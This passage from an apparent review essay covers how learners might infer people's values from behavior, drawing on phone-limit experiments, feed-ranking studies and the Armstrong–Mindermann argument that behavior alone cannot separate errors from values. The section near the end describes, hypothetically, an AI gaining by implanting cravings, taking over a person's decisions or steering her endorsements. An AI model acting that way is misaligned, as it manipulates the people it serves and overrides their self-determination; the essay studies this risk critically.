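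The payment measures habit. If scrolling were not habit-forming, people should have gone back to their old level of use once the money stopped. The limits measure something like present bias, which Allcott and colleagues model as a temptation that people feel in the moment but don't count in advance. Someone whose use matches their plans gains nothing by blocking an app, however strong their habit. Temptation alone would not explain why a three-week payment still had effects six weeks later.

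Carrera and colleagues have shown that people may accept a commitment device to please researchers, or by mistake, without believing they have a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues reply that Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants kept their limits for 12 weeks. On average, participants would also have given up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. Allcott and colleagues then used a method that Carrera and colleagues prefer, asking people how much they valued an offer of payment for cutting back. Someone who expects to overuse the apps should value that offer at more than the money they expect to earn from it. These valuations implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did.

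The results also bear on Becker and Murphy's theory, in which people start cutting back before an announced price rise. A payment for using the apps less works like a price rise, and according to the model, use should have fallen by 16 minutes a day before the payments began. It fell by only about 2 minutes a day in the second half of that period. Yet participants correctly predicted that the effect of the payments would last, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on it.

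### How habit doubles the estimate

Allcott and colleagues' best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, but nobody observed a reduction that large from the limits.

The payment shows how strongly people respond to money. Since $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, a reduction of a full hour would take about $2.68. In their first three weeks the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes. If they removed all temptation, the temptation was worth

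(24.3/60) × $2.68 = $1.09 per hour

A tax of that amount would bring use down to what people would choose for themselves in advance, before any change in habit.

As in Becker and Murphy's theory, the habit is a stock:

next period's stock = 0.299 × (current stock + current use)

Each minute in the stock adds about 1.15 minutes to daily use. Someone with a steady routine of one minute a day maintains a stock of 0.299/(1 − 0.299), or 0.43 minutes, which supports another 0.49 minutes of use. Removing the temptation therefore has a long-run effect of

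24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

The calculation assumes that use changes linearly with price, that habits fade at a constant proportional rate, and that one person's scrolling doesn't affect their friends' scrolling. It also predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as the habit weakens, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week, perhaps because people became less motivated. However, the limits probably did not remove all temptation, because many users extended them, and most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger estimates. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect.

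The 31 percent is also more than users asked for. Facebook was the app they most wanted to use less, and on average they wanted to cut it by 22 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the model predicts what people would do after their habit had weakened, when they would want the apps less. A learner that aimed for a 31 percent reduction would be serving preferences that users don't have yet. That may be right, but it means choosing between a person's earlier and later selves, as with the willing addict.

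The average amount of use caused by self-control problems is a poor guide to individuals. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Discounting everyone's scrolling by a third would make a feed inaccurate for both groups.

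The brief also suggests a way to interpret people's decisions to override their own limits. If temptation fades quickly, someone who has to wait a few minutes before reopening Instagram is deciding about the near future, so the decision should be closer to what they want on reflection. A learner could therefore give more weight to a request for an extension that starts after a delay than to one that reopens the app at once.

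### Which tweets people wanted to see

Time limits reveal little about which posts a person would rather have missed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied that question with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

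The engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological list did, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. But when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological list only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

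Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when their feed is ranked by engagement. A learner that inferred from this that users prefer the engagement-ranked feed would be right on average, though the preference is slight, but it would be wrong to infer that they want the political posts the feed shows them.

People may have rejected angry political tweets partly to give a respectable answer, but Milli and colleagues' next result suggests that this was not the only reason. They simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side was about the same in both feeds. People who were only trying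 to sound respectable would presumably have rejected those attacks too.

The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. The result still shows that a feed can follow people's stated wishes and also reinforce their existing loyalties.

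### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A recommender that keeps learning can also undo an attempt to help users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that a large Chinese short-video platform ran in the spring of 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared.

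Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18 percent. Only 18 percent of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second, so these averages include many users who never saw one. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Their explanation is that the recommender had little evidence of whether some users liked celebrity videos, because it had rarely shown them any. When these users watched the campaign's reminders, the recommender recorded an interest and went on to show them more related entertainment. If they are right, this would be a real case of the feedback loop in which a feed trains on behavior that it caused.

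Random assignment and the size of the sample make the lasting increase hard to doubt, but the explanation is less secure. The changes in what the feed recommended were small. Celebrity videos went from 2.03 to about 2.06 percent of recommendations during the campaign, and gaming videos from 3.92 to 4.07 percent. People awake at 3 a.m. may also watch different things, so the extra use could have caused some of the change in the feed. But Luo and colleagues show that the categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans already watched, which fits their account better.

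Luo and colleagues say the feed came to match users' latent preferences better. A noise-based learner would draw the same inference, but the experiment can't support it, because nobody asked the users whether they were glad to have stayed up. The platform said publicly that it ran the campaign because late-night scrolling harms people. A present-biased viewer who meant to go to bed at midnight would produce the same data as one who had found that they loved celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the change affected users' welfare.

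### Feeds that ask people what they want

If use is ambiguous, a feed could rely more on what people say. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "Movies with inclement weather". Their system adds a new term to the usual ranking formula:

score = predicted engagement + w × (how well the item fits the request)

A language model rates how well sample items fit sample requests, and a smaller, faster model is trained to reproduce those ratings. The system can therefore search the whole catalog for suitable items, whereas many earlier methods could only reorder a short list already selected based on engagement.

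Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes looking for films with this system and eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, their average satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7 with written requests and 4.9 without. Their sense of control averaged 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without. They marked 16 percent of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

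These results are encouraging but limited. With 19 people, the study could have missed a moderate fall in engagement, and it did not follow what they later watched. The request had a weight of 0.995, which left predicted engagement almost no influence, so the study did not test an even balance between the two. People also already choose a film for the evening deliberately, whereas in a feed, someone who asks for thoughtful history videos may still tap on a quarrel when one appears.

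People also find it hard to describe what they want. In Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 400 people each described their ideal BlueSky feed in writing. Some then answered a language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what kinds of post would spoil it. Others revised their descriptions alone, with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the first and 23 percent had no preference. Those who worked alone were split almost evenly.

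A learner should therefore treat a person's first statement as provisional. The interview might also create some of the wishes it records. Brown points out that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them, and thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by making them question who they are. So it is hard to tell whether the second feed was closer to what people had wanted all along or to what they had come to want. Popowski and colleagues did not report whether people kept using either feed.

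Other researchers rank posts by broad values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) showed 141 people pairs of feeds and asked which one had been ranked using a particular value. This tests whether people can recognize the change, which matters if they are to correct a feed that doesn't reflect their values. It doesn't measure whether they are glad of the change.

### How much use people endorse

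Stated preferences can be wrong in ways that make people look more compulsive than they are. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then ten coins to divide among the posts based on what they would want in an ideal feed. It recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so one coin could indicate mild interest. People may also look at a bad article once to find out what it is.

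The phone experiment is a better check because people gave something up to act on their wishes. It also gives reasons not to overstate the problem. At the start, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and 34 percent had no interest at all in setting limits. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. For many of these people, a learner that took heavy use as a sign of value would be mostly right.

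Survey measures of addiction need similar care. In the same survey, 84 percent of participants often or always had at least one symptom of moderate addiction, such as using the phone for longer than intended, and 41 percent had at least one of the more severe symptoms. But the second figure counts anyone who reported any of nine severe symptoms, each of which applied to only 11 percent of people on average. These answers don't amount to a diagnosis, and the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder but has no entry for social media addiction. The problem for value learners doesn't depend on a disorder, though, since a healthy person can lose half an hour a day to videos they didn't mean to watch.

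Cutting back also brought only modest benefits. The payment improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The limits' effect on the index was even smaller and could be due to chance. A few weeks may be too short for larger benefits to appear.

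Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may provide benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. People can overuse something and still be much better off with it. Personalization also seems to help. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists usually calculate such benefits from people's choices, so the figure may include purchases that people regretted. The finding is still a good argument against abandoning behavioral data, and a feed that ignored such data would have to ask each user about thousands of posts.

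Some people use a platform by choice even though they don't like it. The 2026 brief describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues on users who would prefer that a platform did not exist but stay because their friends are there. These users aren't making a mistake when they open the app. A learner could correctly infer that they want to use it today, but it would be wrong to conclude that they would miss it if everyone left.

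### What courts and regulators have decided

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. According to Allcott and colleagues, this was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. Negligence depends on whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused harm, so the jury could reach its verdict without deciding how much of the plaintiff's use, or anyone else's, was unwanted.

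In 2026, the European Commission announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. TikTok can still contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so a platform could break it even if most of its users were content with their feeds.

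American states have also passed laws that apply regardless of what a particular user wants. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to people under 18 unless a parent consents. This rule may be sensible for children, who may be worse at noticing their own self-control problems, but it treats a teenager who scrolls until 2 a.m. the same as one who watches two chess videos.

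Allcott and colleagues suggest a definition that does refer to preferences. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance to be without it but use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a court could not use usage records to tell them apart. It would need evidence like that from the phone limits. For instance, a platform could ask a random sample of users on Sunday whether they want autoplay during the coming week, and what they would pay to have their choice respected.

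## Whether behavior alone can separate errors from values

A court could not determine from usage records alone whether an app is addictive or merely engaging. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that a learner cannot infer what a person wants without further assumptions, even given what that person would do in every possible situation.

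Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a utility function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the utility function into actions, including all of the person's skills and biases. Evans and colleagues' learner could infer both parts for the diner because it considered only a few kinds of planner, such as naive and sophisticated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if a learner considers every kind.

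### Three accounts of one smoker

Suppose a woman always smokes in bars and never smokes anywhere else. At least three accounts fit her behavior.

| Account | Planner | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | Picks the best action, except that bars make her smoke | 1 for not smoking |
| Rational | Always picks the best action | 1 for smoking in bars and for not smoking elsewhere |
| Anti-rational | Always picks the worst action | −1 for smoking in bars and for not smoking elsewhere |

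The three accounts predict the same behavior, even in bars she has never visited, but they would lead an AI to treat her very differently. On the craving account, the AI should suggest meeting friends somewhere other than a bar. On the rational account, it should make sure she has cigarettes when she goes out. On the anti-rational account, it should take her cigarettes away in the bar and urge her to smoke at home.

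Behavior alone rules out no utility function, because for any utility function there is a possible planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed behavior. Ng and Russell's older problem is that several utility functions can make the same behavior optimal. That problem is milder, because watching a rational person in enough different environments would remove most of the ambiguity. When the planner is unknown, more environments need not help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some utility function that fits the person's behavior.

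### Why simplicity does not settle the question

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't help here. Like Kosoy, they measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it.

A computer can generate the woman's behavior from any account that fits it, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates that behavior. Suppose the shortest program for everything she does in her life is a million bits long. The rational account can consist of that program plus, say, 50 bits for a utility function that runs the program and gives 1 to whatever action comes out, and a planner that picks the action with the highest utility. This makes it very close to the shortest possible account. The anti-rational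 account adds only two minus signs, one to the utility function and one to the planner.

The craving account has to produce the same behavior as the rational one and also identify which parts of it are errors. If that takes 10,000 extra bits, and the learner halves an account's probability for each bit, the craving account is 2^9,950 times less probable than the rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that reasonable accounts are longer. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It also depends on judgments that vary from person to person. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and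 some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

These reasons show that a reasonable account is complicated, but so is the behavior. If the woman's brain pursues goals and sometimes gives in to cravings, the shortest program for her behavior could be one that describes that process. The rational account would then be slightly longer, because it would have to contain the same program. The laws of physics are also complicated, and most people still think simplicity helps in finding them.

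The argument from minus signs still holds despite this objection. With both parts reversed, the craving account describes a woman who wants to smoke everywhere and whose planner reliably works against her goals, except that bars make her smoke. This reversed account is absurd, but it fits her behavior just as well and is only a few bits longer. It could be the shorter one in a different but equally sensible programming language.

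Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. Penalizing slow programs does not rule out an account in which the woman values nothing and her planner just produces her behavior, because that account runs about as fast as any other program for the behavior. A learner could require the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex, but it could meet this requirement by using the rational account for half of all situations and the account in which she values nothing for the rest.

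### Kosoy's reply

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that behavior can reveal a utility function. Her ADAM measure favors short accounts, but it also counts how hard it is to score as well as the person does on a utility function. The table applies this measure to the smoker, using invented numbers and assuming that she also runs a restaurant and is resourceful enough to always have cigarettes in a bar.

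| What the woman values | Bits to describe the value | Bits in the shortest program that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting exactly as she does | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Acting in any other way | 1,000,000 | 20 | −999,980 |
| A successful restaurant | 2,000 | 300,000 | 298,000 |
| Cigarettes in bars | 500 | 20,000 | 19,500 |
| Not smoking | 400 | 20 | −380 |

Specifying a reward for acting exactly as she does takes as many bits as the reward gains. The anti-rational account does far worse, because almost any program would score higher on its utility function than she does. The measure also distinguishes wanting the restaurant to succeed from wanting it to fail, which simplicity alone could not do.

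Kosoy's reply therefore works against the utility functions in Armstrong and Mindermann's rational and anti-rational accounts by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it concerns which values or planners are reasonable and cannot come from observation. They say a learner needs one, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

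The reply does not rule out spurious values with short descriptions. In the table, cigarettes get a high score and not smoking gets a negative one, even if the woman has wanted to quit for years.

The value "keep what you have" is harder to judge. If someone turns down every offer to swap, a learner that compares their choices with coin flips accepts this value. A reward for acting exactly as the person does would also have a short description, since it is nearly the same as a reward for keeping things. ADAM rejects both, as it did with the mugs and chocolate bars.

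However, ADAM would also reject the value if it were genuine. A widow who refuses a hundred offers for her late husband's watch leaves the same record as someone who refuses out of inertia. If both had to outwit a determined buyer to keep the watch, ADAM could accept the value for both. ADAM's result depends on how much skill the refusals take, which has little to do with whether they are errors.

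### Learning the errors from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea that a learner might still discover people's errors if it began with weaker assumptions and had plenty of data. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that wrongly blamed present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

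The experiments used simulated people on a grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some people planned perfectly, while others were present-biased, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate how these people planned. One method trained the network first on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The other started it as a nearly perfect planner, then adjusted both the planner and the estimated rewards to fit the data.

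Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an AI would collect by acting on the values it inferred. It collected an average of 90 percent when the network had first practiced with known rewards, and 86 percent when the network started as a good planner. With the same kind of network, it collected 80 percent if the network assumed noisy rationality throughout and 67 percent if it assumed perfect rationality.

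A network that learned the planner and the rewards together without either form of help collected only 3 percent, yet it was the best at predicting behavior. For people who planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72 percent of actions on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the network that started as a good planner. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the network that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

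The neural network also planned less accurately than a conventional algorithm. For noise-free, naively present-biased people, an exact planner that wrongly assumed rationality collected 96 percent of the reward, while the network that had been trained with known rewards collected 91 percent. For noisy people with the same bias, the exact planner collected 48 percent and the network 98 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, designers should combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

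Errors can help a learner infer people's values if it models the errors correctly. *Human irrationality* simulated eight ways of departing from perfect planning. All except a form of loss aversion made people's values easier to infer than perfect planning did, at least at some strengths. In one test, a driver merged into traffic, and the learner had to determine which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the preferences, revealing less than 0.01 bits of the 2 needed to identify them. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and this difference in behavior revealed about 1 bit.

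In those tests, the learner had an exact model of each error. When it instead treated the errors as noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior. It often did much better when its model had the right kind of error but the wrong strength. This suggests that modeling the smoker's cravings could help even if the learner misjudges how strong they are.

A later approach focuses on what people notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan using a simplified picture of the road. A driver who tends to ignore ice may cross a patch of it without enjoying the risk. In a simple simulation, the method accurately estimated how much drivers tended to ignore ice and traffic cones. It was less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the simulated drivers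 noticed them whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator with traffic from real roads, the method recovered other attention biases from about 12 minutes of driving.

Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a standard learner to a driver who ignored ice. Even when the learner could add a bonus for driving on ice, it could not reproduce the driver's behavior. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the learner's model of the driver crossed mainly one of them and sometimes failed to reach its destination. Behavior can therefore be evidence against a spurious value if the learner considers only a few simple utility functions. However, the drivers were simulated, and the method already knew their true rewards and had to infer only their biases. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together to future work.

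### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how easily small mistakes in the model lead to large mistakes about values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observations, the learner could get a person's values badly wrong even if that person's choices differ from the model's predictions by as little as we like. The proof relies on a person with strange habits at exactly the observed actions, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely.

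For better-behaved cases, they prove that

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model's error is how far its predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones. The number c reflects how strongly a change in the person's values affects their choices. If c is large, improving the model reliably reduces the possible error in the inferred values.

The noise-based formula shows why c matters. Suppose a model's prediction of how often someone smokes is off by 0.9 percentage points. With β set to 1, mistaking a rate of 50.9 percent for 50 percent changes the inferred advantage of smoking by only 0.04, while mistaking 99.9 percent for 99 percent changes it by 2.3. The same prediction error therefore distorts the inferred advantage more when a habit is strong, because the person's choices would barely change if their values did.

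Hong and colleagues also collected landings by 10 people playing Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used. The learner had to infer the landing pad's location from a program that imitated the players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As Hong and colleagues made the learner's model more like the players, its estimate steadily improved, with no sign that a small mistake in the model could cause a large error in the estimate. This is reassuring, but the unknown goal was a single number, far simpler than a person's values.

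Skalse and Abate's result about slightly wrong discount rates is less encouraging. An example shows how such a rate can mislead a learner. Suppose a person gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before, and that checking into a hotel is worth 900 and checking out the next day is worth −1,000. At check-in, these cancel (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so the person behaves as if neither existed. With a factor of 0.91, the stay would be worth −10, which could outweigh everything else in the person's life. A learner that assumed 0.91 would see no sign of this in the person's behavior. Scaling up both values would make the mistake larger.

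The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that any change in the person's values would show up in their choices. That assumption excludes cases like the hotel guest's. It seems reasonable when a learner estimates a few ordinary preferences, but much less reasonable when the learner considers every possible utility function. Neither result shows that a large mistake, such as treating a smoker who wants to quit as perfectly rational, is safe.

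### What could break the tie

People judge one another's mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, which a designer could try to build into a learner.

Armstrong's proposal relies on people's preferences about their preferences. The smoker's wish that she did not want cigarettes in bars favors the craving account only if the learner assumes that her wish is evidence about her values. Saying "I want to quit" is also behavior, and the rational account can explain it by assigning her a reward of 1 for saying so.

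Endorsements can also conflict. The smoker may reject both her craving and the strict upbringing that makes her ashamed of every pleasure. Asking her which of these attitudes she endorses may not settle the conflict, because she might have mixed feelings about that answer too, and the questions have to stop somewhere. A 1983 survey study cited by Armstrong and Mindermann found that people's answers can also depend on the order of the questions.

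Regret offers another way to tell errors from values, if people regret their errors more than their good choices. The smoker's regret the next morning would then support the explanation that he smoked because of a craving. But Huckleberry Finn feels guilty after protecting Jim, so a learner that relied on regret would count his loyalty as a mistake. An AI that tried to minimize regret could also succeed by keeping people from finding out what they had missed.

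Choices people make after a correction seem more reliable because they are based on better information. Biechy and colleagues go further and test for bias by making a favorite option fail. But an AI can persuade people while appearing to inform them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an informative advertisement leads people to serve their own utility function better, whereas a manipulative one leads them away from it. The distinction is sensible, but a learner must already have the utility function to apply it.

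Knowledge of how brains decide could help when behavior is completely ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She can call his bet or fold. She might want his money, or she might be in love with him and want him to win. Bob has been betting confidently, so if Alice loves him and judges his hand by his manner, she will call because she expects him to win. She will also call if she wants his money and judges by the cards. The two utility functions are exact opposites here, but both lead to the same action.

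Looking inside Alice's head might show whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. She wants the money if her decision depends on the cards and she calls when she expects to win, and she wants Bob to win if it depends on his manner and she calls when she expects to lose. But brain activity isn't labeled as representing the cards or Bob, so someone has to interpret it and could get it wrong. A person's brain may also have no part that stores values separately from habits.

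A learner can rely less on any one assumption by combining several. If the smoker says she wants to quit, stakes money on quitting, avoids bars when she is calm and regrets most of her cigarettes, the craving account is far more convincing than if she only says she wants to quit. These four signs would be weaker evidence if they had a common cause, such as pressure from one friend.

### An AI that shapes the answers

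An AI that learns from people can have the same effect as that friend, on a much larger scale. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI could have an incentive to change people's preferences even while trying to serve them.

Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure that a woman's present values are her real ones, and gives a 1 percent chance to the theory that she really values whatever the AI makes her want. If the AI leaves her alone, she gets 5 units of utility. It could instead give her a craving for a particular soda and keep her fully supplied, which would be worth 4.98 by her present values and 8 if the second theory is true. The expected utility of doing so is 0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × 4.98 = 5.01, which is more than 5, so the AI creates the craving.

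If the person makes errors, the AI could gain even without the 1 percent, by taking over her decisions and making her pursue her inferred values perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann say their framework does not yet include a concept of self-determination that would count against this.

Asking for endorsement does not remove the incentive. An AI that had an incentive to keep the smoker smoking could ask whether she enjoys relaxing with old friends, and record her answer as approval of the evenings in the bar. It could also tell her for months that quitting makes people miserable, and then ask what she really wants. By then she might sincerely endorse smoking.

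Kosoy's proposed AI would learn only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing them afterward. This resembles Armstrong's suggestion of using the previous year's behavior. Kosoy argues that the AI could still infer the user's entire policy, including what they would have done in situations that never arose. So in principle it could work out how the user would have responded to accurate information.

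This would protect users from the AI that serves them, but not from earlier influences. If someone's feed has already strengthened a scrolling habit, the record would include that habit. A fixed cutoff could also make the AI ignore real changes of mind. If the smoker becomes a mother and starts to care much more about her health, her earlier self is a poor guide to what she wants now.

### Whether preferences are the wrong target

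In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should not make people's preferences the target of alignment at all. They object that preferences leave out the reasons and values behind a choice, and that people may be unable to compare some of the things they care about. A utility function also does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

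A pharmacy's AI assistant, for example, would not need to decide whether a customer truly values smoking. Like a good pharmacist, it could answer questions honestly, mention treatments that help people quit, and then respect the customer's decision. A wrong inference about the customer's values would also do less damage, because the assistant would have no authority to hide their cigarettes or arrange their evenings.

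An assistant's role still leaves it with decisions that depend on what the person wants. If a customer has turned down help twice, the assistant has to decide whether a third offer would be welcome or nagging. To follow a standard such as "offer help to people who want to quit," it has to recognize who wants to quit, and a film recommender could hardly do its job without inferring tastes. Errors can also affect which standards people agree to. People may support a rule when they hear how many lives it saves but oppose the same rule when they hear how many people will die, or they may favor an existing rule just because it exists.

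Defenders of role-based standards could answer that people can openly debate and revise public rules, whereas a utility function inside a learner is hard to challenge. This is a good reason to restrict what an AI may do based on an inferred preference. Within those limits, the pharmacy's assistant would still serve the smoker better if it could distinguish her craving from her considered wishes.
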